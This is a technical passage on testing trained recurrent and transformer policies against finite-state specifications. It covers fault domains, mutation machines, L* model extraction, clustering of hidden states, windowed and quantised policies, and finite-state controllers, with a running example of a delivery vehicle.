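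### How often faults lie within reach

Vaandrager and Melse call for evidence on how often faulty implementations of real systems fall within the new domain for small k. In their talk, they gave a first indication based on 21 models of clients and servers for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. With A as the normal course of a connection, eleven models had no state outside A. In seven, the furthest state was one input away from A, and in three it was three inputs away.

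These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The models had only 6 to 15 states, and they came from model learning, which itself relies on conformance tests to find missing states. A learner is most likely to miss states far from the normal course. The implementations were also conventional programs for a protocol with a prescribed order of messages.

The talk still listed a proper empirical study as future work. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) mentions k-A-completeness alongside the older guarantee, so the idea has reached the model-learning literature. For trained policies, slow drift in a memory cell is a specific reason to doubt that a small k is enough.

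### Listing the suspected faults

A tester who knows which mistakes are likely can list them instead of bounding size or distance. *Test Generation Driven by User-Defined Fault Models* (Koufareva, Petrenko and Yevtushenko, 1999) represents such a list as a mutation machine, a finite state machine that can have several outputs and next states for the same state and input. Choosing one option for each state and input gives one possible implementation, and the fault domain is the set of all such implementations. If every output and next state is allowed for every state and input, this fault domain is the same as the one defined by the ordinary state bound.

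One example has a specification with three states and a mutation machine with four, whose options combine to give 256 possible implementations. The W-suite for up to four states has eight tests with 42 inputs in total, but two tests, xyy and xxyy, with seven inputs in total, exclude every faulty machine among the 256.

For a short list of machines, a program can tabulate which tests detect which machines and pick a small set of tests that covers them all. For a longer list, it runs the specification and the mutation machine side by side and records the pairs of states they can reach. It can stop early at some pairs. In the example, the specification's start state outputs 0 on y and state 2 of the mutation machine always outputs 1, so applying y once exposes any implementation that reaches this pair. The program can also stop if the same implementation state appears with two different specification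 states, because a sequence that separates those two specification states will expose the fault.

Mutation machines can handle long counters with a short test suite. Suppose the vehicle's mutation machine has the same chain of states as F_30, but each of its thirty states may output either S or G on the next c. This gives 2³⁰ possible vehicles, about 1.07 billion, of which one conforms. Thirty tests, each with a run of 1 to 30 p readings followed by c, exclude all the others. The tests total 495 inputs and take about 50 seconds at ten readings a second.

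This requires assuming that every other transition is correct. A vehicle that goes wrong after ten alternations of p and c passes all thirty tests.

### A plausible fault list for a trained network

Koufareva and colleagues leave the choice of faults to the user. Known weaknesses of a recurrent policy's architecture suggest some faults to include. For an LSTM, these are mainly counting faults. A contracting or affine policy may lose something it should remember. In the emergency-button example, the tester can replace the locked state with a chain of 1,000 states, any of which may return to driving on a clear reading. Pressing the button and then applying 1,001 clear readings rules out the whole chain in one test.

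A policy may also treat two specification states alike because training rarely required it to tell them apart. The vehicle that fails to restart its countdown has this fault, and the ordinary suite for k = 0 already covers it. To find more faults to include in the fault model, the tester can examine failures of earlier training checkpoints or of the same architecture trained with different random seeds.

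None of this supports the other half of the assumption, that transitions not on the list are correct. In a hand-written program, a change to one branch often leaves the code for other states untouched, and a reviewer can check that code separately. A network uses the same weights in every state, so a training error in one situation can alter its behaviour in others. A mutation machine allows for many simultaneous faults, but only where it includes alternative transitions. It is therefore better used to generate additional tests for a trained policy than as the sole basis for a guarantee.

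### Leaving out inputs that should not matter

Kruger and colleagues make structural assumptions that restrict how the implementation can reach its extra states. These assumptions suit systems in which many inputs usually do nothing or lead only to an error state. They also suit systems that use some inputs only at the start, for example to log in, or that use certain inputs together within one component. In each case, the tester can draw most of the middle part of a test from a smaller set of inputs.

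Kruger and colleagues introduce the idea with a coffee machine that has four inputs: coffee, espresso, tea and a one-euro coin. In the two-state model under test, espresso and tea never change the state. The W-suite for two extra states has 112 tests, but only 12 remain if the middle part of each test uses only coffee and the coin.

In the general construction, the last two inputs of the middle part still come from the full alphabet. For the policy with ten detector labels at k = 10, the W-method needs 300 billion longest sequences. If only two labels can lead to extra states, the new suite needs 3 · 2⁹ · 10² = 153,600 of them.

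Kruger and colleagues acknowledge that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot check these assumptions. They therefore combine several restricted suites and use whichever has found the most errors so far during learning. This speeds up the search for faults even if some of the assumptions are false. The method made it possible to learn large industrial models that could not be learned before, although the gain on small and medium-sized models was limited.

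The assumption about inactive inputs is risky for a recurrent policy. Suppose the vehicle's specification ignores u, the label for unclassifiable frames, in every state. Ordinary code may discard u without changing any variable, but a recurrent network normally updates its hidden vector after every reading, including u. A long series of u readings can therefore produce the kind of drift that the tester needs to find. If the surrounding code removes u before it reaches the network, the assumption holds by construction.

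### What happens outside the assumed domain

Test suites can also catch faults outside their guarantee. In *Experimental Evaluation of a Novel Equivalence Class Partition Testing Strategy*, Hübner, Huang and Peleska (2015) measured this on two safety-critical controllers. One was a ceiling speed monitor, which warns a train driver about excessive speed and applies the brakes if necessary. The other was an airbag controller, which fires after three consecutive plausible crash readings from two sensors.

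They wrote a correct Java version of each controller, with 148 and 70 lines of code. A mutation tool then produced altered versions, each with a single change such as a different comparison operator or a deleted statement. Removing the versions that still behaved correctly left 351 faulty speed monitors and 199 faulty airbag controllers.

The suites came from the W-method with no extra states, applied to classes of input values. Hübner and colleagues varied how finely they divided the inputs, and used either fixed values from each class or a new random value each time. For comparison, they ran purely random tests of the same number and length. The table gives the share of faulty versions that each approach detected:

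| Controller and input classes | Tests | W-suite, fixed values | W-suite, random values | Random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed monitor, coarsest classes | 21 | 62% | 76% | 34% |
| Speed monitor, classes follow guard conditions | 186 | 87% | 88% | 63% |
| Speed monitor, boundary values added | 610 | 93% | 100% | 80% |
| Airbag, coarsest classes | 368 | 89% | 96% | 66% |
| Airbag, boundary values added | 3,248 | 99% | 100% | 68% |

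According to Hübner and colleagues' presentation slides, only about half of the faulty versions lay outside the fault domain, so the percentages include many faults that the suite was certain to find. If that proportion held for the speed monitor's coarsest suite, 50 of its 62 percentage points would be guaranteed, and the suite would have found only about a quarter of the faults outside its domain. The perfect scores in the second-to-last column need no such correction, but they cover only the faults that the tool produced.

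Finer input classes helped more than repeated random values. For the speed monitor, 453 tests with random values from the coarsest classes found only 82 per cent of the faults. The 186 tests based on guard conditions found more, even with fixed values.

Random testing did much worse on the airbag controller because many of its faults appear only after a particular long sequence. Raising the number of random tests from 368 to 3,248 increased the score by only two percentage points. On the speed monitor, where every mode is within two steps of every other, 3,002 random tests found 92 per cent of the faults.

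Vaandrager and Melse suggest that k-A-completeness helps explain the strength of W- and Wp-suites outside their original domain. Confirming this would require a count of the detected faults that exceeded the state bound but still lay within reach of A, which Hübner and colleagues do not report.

The results apply only partly to trained policies. Each faulty version was a correct program with one small edit, and there is no reason to think training errors resemble such edits. The experiment also did not target faults at the end of long chains. Hübner and colleagues warn that random values do not help with such faults and propose adding a random sequence to the end of every test.

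The chance that a random tail exposes F_30 depends on how its readings are correlated. If c and p are equally likely at each reading, a tail of 1,000 readings exposes F_30 with a probability of less than one in a million. If each reading instead repeats the previous one with probability 0.95, runs last 20 readings on average, and a tail of the same length exposes F_30 with a probability of more than 99 per cent. Neither tail is likely to contain the 6,000 consecutive p readings that a slower drift would require.

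Choosing new random values does carry over to learned policies. If 5 per cent of the frames in a class trigger a fault in some state, ten frames chosen independently at random from that class have a 40 per cent chance of revealing it in that state, and fifty have a 92 per cent chance. With a recurrent policy, the tester still has to choose frames that form a plausible sequence.

### What the tester may claim

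A policy that passes a W-, Wp- or HSI-suite either conforms or has a distinguishable state more than k inputs away from every state that A reaches. For the vehicle at k = 10, this rules out faulty policies with up to 4,095 states if every state lies within that distance. The claim must name A as well as k, because a suite built from one state cover can miss faults in the domain of another. A suite from the H-, SPY- or SPYH-method supports only the claim about the number of states, unless the tester has checked that the suite also meets the requirements for k-A-completeness.

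With a mutation machine, the tester may claim that the policy has none of the listed faults if it otherwise behaves as the machine prescribes. With a reduced alphabet, the tester must list in the claim the inputs assumed not to lead to extra states. All these claims still depend on the usual premises, such as a reliable reset and deterministic behaviour.

A mutation score can justify choosing one test suite over another, provided the artificial faults resemble those the policy is likely to have, but it does not extend any of these guarantees.

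## Extracting a finite model and testing against it

Most of the test suites described so far need a reference model, which a trained policy often lacks. Model learning runs the policy on input sequences, records the outputs, and builds a finite state machine from them. A program can then compare this machine with a specification, or check that it obeys a rule, for input sequences of every length. These checks are exact for the machine, but the machine may not describe the policy correctly.

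### Learning the vehicle step by step

Most model-learning methods descend from the L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. The learner is a program that uses two kinds of query. A membership query runs one input sequence from reset and records the outputs. An equivalence query determines whether a guessed machine behaves exactly like the policy and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, which is an input sequence on which the two differ. Muškardin (2024) explains in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* that a recurrent network fits this scheme easily, because the learner only has to reset the hidden state to a fixed value and feed in one input at a time.

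Suppose the vehicle's trained policy behaves exactly as specified, but nobody knows this yet. The learner applies c and p at the start and again after a few short histories. At the start, c gives G and p gives S. After p, pc or pp, both readings give S. These are two different patterns of response, so the learner's first guess has two states, one in which the vehicle drives and one in which it stays stopped forever.

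The equivalence query returns the counterexample pccc. The policy outputs S, S, S, G, while the guess gives S four times. The guess treats the histories p and pc as the same state, but the policy responds to cc with S, S after p and with S, G after pc. The learner therefore adds cc to its table:

| History | On c | On p | On cc | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | G | S | G, G | D |
| p | S | S | S, S | W2 |
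| pc | S | S | S, G | W1 |
| c | G | S | G, G | D |
| pp | S | S | S, S | W2 |
| pcc | G | S | G, G | D |
| pcp | S | S | S, S | W2 |

The first three rows all differ, so there are three states, and the other four rows give the remaining transitions. The second guess is the vehicle's specification, and the next equivalence query returns no counterexample.

Each counterexample adds at least one state to the guess, so a policy with s distinguishable states needs at most s − 1 counterexamples. Adriaensen and Maene (2024) point out in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* that L*, which uses queries, needs time polynomial in the number of states, whereas finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard. Anyone who builds a model from an agent's logs alone faces the NP-hard problem.

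### Where the state bound comes back

A tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot directly answer an equivalence query. Testers usually run a conformance suite instead, with the current guess as the specification. If the guess has s states and the policy passes a suite that is complete for k extra states, the guess is correct as long as the policy has at most s + k distinguishable states.

Suppose the policy is F_5, the seven-state vehicle that moves off at the first clear reading after five or more consecutive p readings. The learner reaches the same three-state guess as before. With k = 2, the suite has 16 maximal tests, none with more than four p readings in a row. F_5 passes them all, and the learner returns a model identical to the specification.

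With k = 3, the suite has 32 maximal tests, including pppppcc. On that test, F_5 outputs G at the sixth reading, and the learner adds the endings of the counterexample (c, pc, ppc and so on) to its table. The histories p to ppppp now all have different rows, so this one counterexample brings the guess from three states to the correct seven.

If the final model equals the specification, extraction gives the same guarantee as running the W-suite for the specification directly. Extraction is more useful when there is no full reference model. Without one, proving that a vehicle with at most 13 states obeys the waiting rule took about 550 billion tests. If the learner produces the three-state model, its last equivalence query needs 4,096 tests for the same 13-state bound, and a program can then check the waiting rule, or any other rule, on the model.

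The tester can also check the rule before the model is finished. If a guess breaks the rule, the tester runs the offending sequence on the policy. If the policy also breaks the rule, the fault is real. If it doesn't, the guess is wrong and the sequence is used to improve it. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* uses the rule to guide the learning and reports that this finds small counterexamples to the rule fast. The method also generalises them by "pumping", or repeating a loop in the model. In the model of F_5, the last state loops on p, so the model also predicts the fault after runs of six, sixty or six hundred p readings. The tester should confirm a few of these on the policy, since the learner never tried runs that long.

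### Searching the hidden space for counterexamples

A tester with access to the hidden vector can look for counterexamples in another way. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) extracted automata from GRU and LSTM networks that accept or reject strings. Their method maintains two models of the network. L* builds one, and the other divides the hidden space into regions and treats each region as a state. It takes each region's transitions from the first hidden vector that reached that region. When the two models disagree on a string, running the string through the network shows which model is wrong about it.

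The search begins with a single region and follows both models in parallel, shortest strings first. It looks for two kinds of conflict:

- The network and the L* model classify a string differently. The string is then a counterexample.
- Two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the L* model. Some separating sequence tells those two states apart, so the program runs it on the network after each string. If the network contradicts the L* model, this gives a counterexample. Otherwise the two hidden vectors belong in different regions, and the program splits the region between them.

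The split uses a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud use hyperplanes to partition the space instead. Each split in Weiss and colleagues' method adds only one region, so the number of regions stays small even for large networks. The first split is an exception and cuts the space along several dimensions at once, ten in their experiments, because the search otherwise tends to accept tiny, wrong models.

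Weiss and colleagues note that the two models can agree without either matching the network. For example, the search can miss the fault in F_5. Suppose the guess is the three-state specification and the hidden vectors after p and pp fall in the same region. Both match W2, so there is no conflict. The search continues only from the first vector in each region, so it never tries a run of three p readings, let alone five, and it accepts the guess. Finding the fault depends on whether an earlier split happened to separate p from pp.

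The method worked well on simple tasks. The Tomita grammars are seven small benchmark languages whose automata have at most five states. The method took under two seconds to recover the correct automaton from a two-layer GRU network trained on each language. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 GRU and LSTM networks, with hidden sizes from 50 to 500, on random languages with five or ten states. Extraction settled on exactly the intended automaton within 30 seconds for 36 of them. In one case it accepted a two-state model of a network trained on a five-state language.

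An older method by Omlin and Giles divides every hidden dimension into equal intervals before extraction starts. Even with two intervals per dimension, this created 2⁵⁰ regions for the smallest networks. Extraction was still incomplete after 1,000 seconds, often with more than 60,000 states.

### Faults in networks with perfect test scores

The same search found errors in networks that had made none on their training and test sets. Three of these networks had 100 hidden units per layer and perfect scores on at least 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings:

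| Task | Network | A string it wrongly accepted | Last model within 400 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | LSTM | 25.net | 134 states |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters between them | LSTM | aca11 | 118 states |
| Unnested lists in JSON, a data format | GRU | a list with no closing bracket | 441 states |

The digit task shows the risk of stopping early. The learner produced exactly the intended automaton after 9.5 seconds. The search took another 85 seconds to find the counterexample *aca11*, so a tester who allowed only one minute would have reported a perfect match.

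Random sampling was much weaker than searching through the hidden space. On balanced parentheses, where most random strings are unbalanced, random tests gave models that were correct up to a nesting depth of two or three within 400 seconds, while the search reached depth eight. The search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU network accepted and the random tests missed.

Extraction never finished for the large models in the table, but each model still gives a lower bound on the number of distinguishable states in its network, because L* creates a new state only when the network's answers require it. The network for JSON lists has at least 441 states, although a small automaton suffices for the task. A model's size does not indicate how closely it matches its network. The 118-state model agreed with its network on the whole training set, while the 134-state model of the email network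 did hardly better than guessing on its training set.

### Conformance testing as the equivalence query

Muškardin observes that all active learning algorithms return the same model if the equivalence query finds every counterexample, so the quality of the result depends on how well the query finds them. He proposes ignoring the hidden state and using conformance tests built from the current guess.

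He and his colleagues compared this approach with Weiss and colleagues' search and with a method by Mayr and Yovine, which relies on random tests and a probabilistic guarantee. The networks had learned Tomita grammars and balanced parentheses. Conformance testing found counterexamples that refuted models learned by the other techniques, and it produced more accurate models overall. A likely reason is that its tests start from every state of the guessed model and continue regardless of the hidden vectors. The search through the hidden space abandons a path as soon as it enters a region it has already explored.

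This approach won TAYSIR, a 2023 competition on extracting simple models from recurrent networks and transformers. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, describe how the models changed when they tested harder or longer:

| Competition network | Smaller model | After stronger testing or longer learning |
|---|---|---|
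| Dataset 2 | 8 states, 100% accuracy | 10 states |
| Dataset 6 | 18 states, error rate 0.0002% | Many counterexamples, and a much larger model |
| Dataset 1 | 200 states, error rate 0.12% | 7,708 states, error rate 0.075% |
| Dataset 8 | No meaningful structure | Learning never settled, and accuracy did not improve |

An error rate of 0.0002 per cent means one wrong answer in 500,000 strings, yet conformance tests easily found more errors in the 18-state model. Muškardin and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a regular language imperfectly, so the 18 states describe what its developers intended and the extra states describe its mistakes. A tester who discards those mistakes as noise would miss the faults that matter in a safety test.

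The growth for dataset 1 suggests a different problem. The network may have learned a language with nested structure, which finite automata can only approximate. Making the extracted model nearly forty times larger removed less than half of the remaining errors. When a model grows like this, longer extraction is unlikely to produce a finite machine that a tester can use as a reference.

In a second part of the competition, the networks returned numbers instead of yes or no. The team divided the observed values into 10 to 200 intervals and used each value's interval as the output, which gave models with 55 to 1,412 states. A tester could treat the vehicle's speed the same way. The resulting model describes only which interval the speed falls in, so the tester can check a rule such as "below 0.1 metres per second" only if that limit is an interval boundary.

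### When clusters merge distinct states

A simpler extraction method records the hidden vectors that a network visits, groups nearby ones into clusters and treats each cluster as a state. It assumes nearby vectors lead to the same future behaviour. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, using 1,350 networks trained on 59 regular languages. They knew the smallest correct automaton for each language, so they could run it alongside the network and label each hidden vector with the automaton's state.

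They then measured the ambiguity of each cluster. If a fraction f_q of the vectors in a cluster belongs to state q, and the automaton has n states, the ambiguity is

−Σ f_q · log_n f_q

summed over all states q present in the cluster. It is 0 if all the vectors share one true state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all n. For the vehicle, a cluster with 95 per cent of its vectors from W2 and 5 per cent from W1 has an ambiguity of 0.18. For testing, even this small mixture matters, because a model built on that cluster cannot tell whether the vehicle has one or two clear readings left to wait.

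The hidden vectors usually contained enough information to tell the states apart. Logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on the true labels, separated them perfectly in 91 per cent of the networks. Clustering without the labels was less reliable. The k-means algorithm, which divides the vectors into a chosen number of clusters, gave a perfect result in only 58 per cent of cases, even with eight clusters per true state. Its average ambiguity was 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. Another algorithm, mean shift, was almost always perfect at its finest setting, but it sometimes produced about 1,500 clusters for 2,500 vectors, which left so few vectors per cluster that there was little chance of mixing states.

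Having more clusters than states is harmless because minimisation merges the duplicates. Merging distinct states is the dangerous error, and Muškardin and colleagues conclude that safety-critical applications such as autonomous driving cannot rely on clustering alone. The zero ambiguity in the good cases also applies only to the sampled vectors, which came mostly from strings of up to 15 symbols.

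A tester with a specification can look for merged states directly by running the specification alongside the policy and labeling each hidden vector with the specification's current state. If one cluster contains two labels, the tester resumes the policy from vectors with each label and applies the separating sequence for those states. If the responses differ, the cluster is too coarse. If they are the same, the policy itself does not distinguish the two states, which is a fault.

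### Models that agree only on short inputs

A transformer computes each output from all the inputs so far, rather than from a hidden vector that it updates at each step. Adriaensen and Maene applied Weiss and colleagues' method to transformers by treating the vector of activations just before the output layer as the hidden state. They extracted Moore machines, in which, unlike in Mealy machines, the output depends only on the current state. Zhang, Wei and Sun instead trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extracted an automaton from that network, so their automaton describes the imitation rather than the transformer itself.

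Adriaensen and Maene trained three small, one-layer transformers on each of seven simple languages, using sequences of 32 symbols. They then compared each extracted machine with its network on sequences of 100 symbols. For five of the languages, extraction returned the intended machine for all three networks.

Extraction gave misleading results for parity. In this task the network must track whether it has received an odd or even number of ones, which takes two states. The transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and near the end of the long sequences they were right only 46 per cent of the time. Extraction still returned the correct two-state machine for two of the three networks, within a quarter of a second, because the search had tried only short strings, on which the networks were correct. Similarly, for parentheses nested up to two deep, extraction recovered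 the intended machine for all three networks, although their first error came after 45 symbols on average.

One can check for this failure with little compute by running the extracted model and the policy side by side on sequences far longer than any used during learning. As in other tests of an LSTM policy, the sequences should include long constant runs and repeated patterns.

Extraction was more successful at showing what training had left out. When Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid sequences, the transformers did not learn the state that a sequence enters once it becomes invalid. For three languages, the extracted machines matched the intended ones except that they lacked this state. Such a network can still score perfectly on a common accuracy measure. A policy could likewise fail to learn the vehicle's emergency lock if nobody pressed the button in the training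 recordings. An extracted model would probably show immediately that the state is missing, but only if the learner's input alphabet includes the button.

### Coverage by extracted states

Extracted states can also help choose tests when nobody claims that the model is exact. *DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) applies k-means to the hidden vectors a network produces on its training data and measures which of the resulting states a test suite reaches. One of its six criteria is the share of states in which a test input ends but no training input did. Another counts final vectors so far outside the known clusters that they need new states.

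Golshanrad and Faghih evaluated the method on images of digits and short spoken commands. The networks' accuracy in the areas covered by the criteria differed significantly from their overall accuracy, which suggests that the criteria pick out unusual inputs. A separate model that used the extracted states to predict the networks' errors reached an area under the ROC curve above 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

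Counting new states outside the known clusters seems well suited to detecting slow drift in an LSTM policy. During a long run of p readings, the memory cell may leave its training range well before the vehicle's action changes. A rising number of new states would then give the tester a reason to extend the run.

Their "purity" measure for choosing the number of clusters is high if inputs that end in the same cluster mostly receive the same predicted label. It needs to be used with care because it ignores future outputs, which distinguish states in conformance testing. For example, a cluster that merges W2 and W1 would be perfectly pure because the vehicle's last output is S in both cases.

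A test suite that covered every extracted state would still not be complete. Covering every transition of the vehicle's specification was not enough, and clusters from training data are a less reliable guide than a specification.

### What the tester may claim

If the last equivalence query was a complete suite for k extra states and found no counterexample, then either the final model, which has s states, matches the policy on every input sequence, or the policy has at least s + k + 1 distinguishable states. So if the policy has at most s + k distinguishable states, any rule that a program proves on the model also holds for the policy. Both results depend on the usual premises, including a reliable reset and deterministic behaviour.

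The tester cannot claim equivalence if the equivalence query was a search through the hidden space, a set of random tests or a suite that ran out of time. Even without a state bound, every violation the tester has confirmed on the policy is real, and the policy has at least as many distinguishable states as the L* model.

A model size that stays the same through many rounds of testing gives no upper limit on the number of states, and neither does a table of histories that has stopped gaining new rows. The constant size means only that the equivalence queries used so far found nothing new, so a report should state which queries were used, how long they ran and how long their longest sequences were.

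## Building the policy so that the bound can be checked

A developer who controls the policy's design can limit what it stores, so that nobody has to guess how many states it has. The policy may receive only a fixed number of recent readings, or it may round its memory to a few values. A small explicit controller can also replace the network, or monitor it and override its actions. These designs let a person or a program check the code instead of relying on an assumption about hidden behaviour, though they usually reduce performance somewhat.

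### A fixed window of readings

A windowed policy stores only its last w readings. At every step, it starts from the same initial hidden vector, processes those readings in order and returns the action for the last one. Two histories that end in the same w readings therefore lead to the same action.

With two possible inputs and w = 10, the tester can run all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 windows. The shorter histories just after start-up are covered by the beginnings of these tests, so they need no separate tests. At ten readings a second, the whole set takes about 17 minutes.

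Running every window proves conformance only if the specification also depends on no more than the last w readings. Suppose the delivery vehicle's policy has w = 2 and outputs G exactly when both readings are c, counting readings before the start as c. It gives the right outputs on all four tests of two readings (cc, cp, pc and pp), but on pcc it moves off one reading early. A program can rule this out by running every window through the specification from each of its states and checking that the last output never depends on the starting state. The vehicle's specification fails this check for w = 2 and passes it for w = 3, so a policy with a window of three readings needs only eight tests.

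The emergency lock fails the check for every w. A developer who wants a windowed policy has to store such long-term facts outside the network, for example in an ordinary program variable that records whether someone has pressed the button.

A window also requires more computation, because a recurrent network with w = 10 processes ten readings for every action instead of one. Each reading added to the window doubles the number of tests. A window of w = 20 needs about a million tests, which take 24 days in real time or about a second in a simulator that runs a million tests a second. With ten detector labels, the same simulator needs nearly three hours for w = 10 and about three million years for w = 20.

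### How older information gets past the window

A policy designed to use only a window of recent readings can still depend on older ones, because programs often store intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. For example, each layer of a transformer might combine the results for the last w readings from the layer below. If the program caches these results, the one for a reading nine steps back already includes information from earlier readings. With L layers, the action can depend on the last L(w − 1) + 1 readings. Four layers with w = 10 reach back 37 readings, which means about 137 billion tests instead of 1,024. If a program drops old readings but carries a recurrent network's hidden vector forward, the window doesn't limit how far back the readings that affect the action can go.

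A policy can also carry information through its own actions. If each observation includes the previous action, the policy can encode an old event in its choice of action, read it back from the window and encode it again. The tester then has to count the action as part of the input. With two possible readings and two possible actions at each step, a ten-step window has 4¹⁰ possible contents, or about a million. Step counters and the running averages used to rescale sensor data may also carry information from before the window.

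To find such leaks, the tester can list every variable in the code that survives from one step to the next. The tester can also give the policy the same window after several long, different histories and compare its scores for G and S, not just its actions, because a leak may change the scores slightly long before it changes an action. Identical scores in a few thousand trials don't prove there is no leak, so the tester still needs to inspect the code.

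### Regular resets

Clearing the hidden vector after every w readings takes less computation, because the network processes each reading only once. The policy's action then depends only on the readings since the last reset, so testing every sequence of w readings again covers everything the policy can do between resets.

A reset also erases facts that the specification requires the policy to remember. If a person appears at the last reading before a reset, the policy forgets the person and the vehicle drives off at the next clear reading. Every test of ten readings still passes, because none of them spans a reset. A developer can avoid this fault by resetting the policy only when the specification is in its start state, for example while the vehicle is parked at the depot. This gives a usable bound only if trips are short, because w is then the number of readings in the longest trip.

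Another option is to save one hidden vector for each state of the specification. A small piece of code tracks the specification's current state and loads the matching vector after every w readings. For the vehicle with w = 10, the tester runs all 1,024 sequences from each of the three saved vectors, for a total of 3,072 tests. If the policy passes and the tracking code is correct, the policy conforms on sequences of any length.

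### Rounding the memory to a few values

A quantised policy keeps its memory across any number of readings but stores it in a few discrete units. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) introduced a way to convert a trained network into such a policy. The method uses a quantised bottleneck network, which is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The quantised bottleneck network rounds each unit in that layer to −1, 0 or 1.

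The developer first runs the trained policy and records its hidden vectors, then trains the autoencoder to reproduce them. Before rounding, each middle unit applies the function

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x),

which is flat around x = 0 and so makes it easier for a unit to settle on 0. The developer then inserts the autoencoder into the loop that carries the hidden vector to the next step. From then on, only the rounded values pass from one step to the next. If the policy's performance drops, further training on the original policy's recorded runs teaches it to reproduce the original action probabilities.

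With B three-valued units, the policy has at most 3ᴮ states. Four units give at most 81 states, but 64 units give up to about 3.4 × 10³⁰. Even 81 states are too many for a W-suite. However, a program with access to the network can calculate the next code and the action for all 81 codes and both readings. It can then compare the resulting machine with the specification by following at most 3 · 81 = 243 pairs of states. The comparison is exact and needs no assumption about extra states.

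Rounding also stops small errors from adding up. If a unit should be 1 and drifts to 0.9, rounding restores it to 1 before the next reading. A quantised policy can therefore hold the emergency lock indefinitely, which neither a windowed nor a contracting policy can do. It can still count, but its number of codes limits how far. The faulty vehicle F_r has r + 2 states, so a policy with 81 codes cannot behave like F_r for any r above 79.

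Koul and colleagues applied the method to policies for six Atari games, using 64 or 128 memory units. The ranges in the table cover four combinations of memory and observation units:

| Game | Original score | Score after rounding | States seen in play | States after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
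| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

Four policies lost little or none of their score, while the Breakout policy lost almost half or more. In Breakout, the player must press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The original policy did this, but the quantised one waited until the game timed out, because the autoencoder had reproduced the memory poorly in this rare situation. A safety-critical policy could lose its response to a rare hazard in the same way.

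Using fewer memory units can produce a more complex machine. One of the small benchmark languages requires a network to track whether the numbers of zeros and ones it has received are each even, which takes four states. The machine extracted with 16 units had exactly four states and made no errors, but with eight units it had 115 states after minimisation and its accuracy fell to 96 per cent. Rounding too coarsely had damaged the memory and added distinguishable faulty states.

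Training a quantised policy from the start would avoid the conversion, but Koul and colleagues could not obtain good Atari policies that way.

### Why the observed state counts are not bounds

The state counts in the table come from watching the policies play. The extraction program records which code follows which and builds a transition table, which omits any combination of code and observation that never occurred. The method also rounds the features of each image to 100 three-valued units, which allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ different observations, too many for a full transition table to be practical. For these games, the proven limit is still 3⁶⁴ or 3¹²⁸ states.

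Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found evidence, in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, that much of the apparent simplicity comes from the games themselves. They examined seven deterministic Atari games, which play out identically whenever the player takes the same actions. In every game, they could remove all branches that depended on the screen, leaving a fixed sequence of actions, without lowering the score. One Boxing policy had 1,274 states and no branches even before this pruning, so its machine was essentially a recording of one game. In versions with random events, different episodes produced many non-overlapping states.

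The same paper includes three control tasks with some randomness. On CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, four memory units were enough for the maximum score of 500, and the machine used seven states. On Lunar Lander, which requires landing a spacecraft with three thrusters, the machines had about 1,400 states:

| Task | Memory units | States | Score | States after minimisation | Score after minimisation |
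|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 7 | 500 | 3 | 500 |
| CartPole | 8 | 8 | 500 | 3 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander, coarser observations | 32 | 1,426 | 180.4 | 41 | 165 |
| Lunar Lander, finer observations | 32 | 1,389 | 204.9 | 19 | 147 |

Minimising a complete machine merges only equivalent states, so it cannot change the machine's behaviour. The lower Lunar Lander scores therefore suggest that the transition table has gaps. Danesh and colleagues used a minimisation method designed for incomplete machines, which can merge states whose recorded behaviour does not conflict, even if the policy treats them differently in cases that were not recorded. For this reason, a tester should not use 19 or 41 as the policy's number of states. The comparison with the vehicle's specification avoids this problem by calculating every transition, but it requires a finite list of inputs as well as discrete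 memory.

### Replacing the network with a finite-state controller

If the extracted machine performs well enough, the developer can deploy it instead of the network. The tester then evaluates the machine itself, so its fidelity to the network no longer matters. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which model environments where actions have random effects and the policy sees only an observation z of the true state s.

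A finite-state controller has a set of memory nodes. In node n, it takes action a with probability δ(a | n, z) and moves to node n′ with probability η(n′ | n, z). The environment moves from s to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). Together, they form a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left open, whose transition probabilities are

P(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a).

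A model checker solves linear equations for this chain to find the probability that the controller satisfies a requirement. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) states that the corresponding probability for a recurrent network cannot be found analytically, so developers normally estimate it by simulation.

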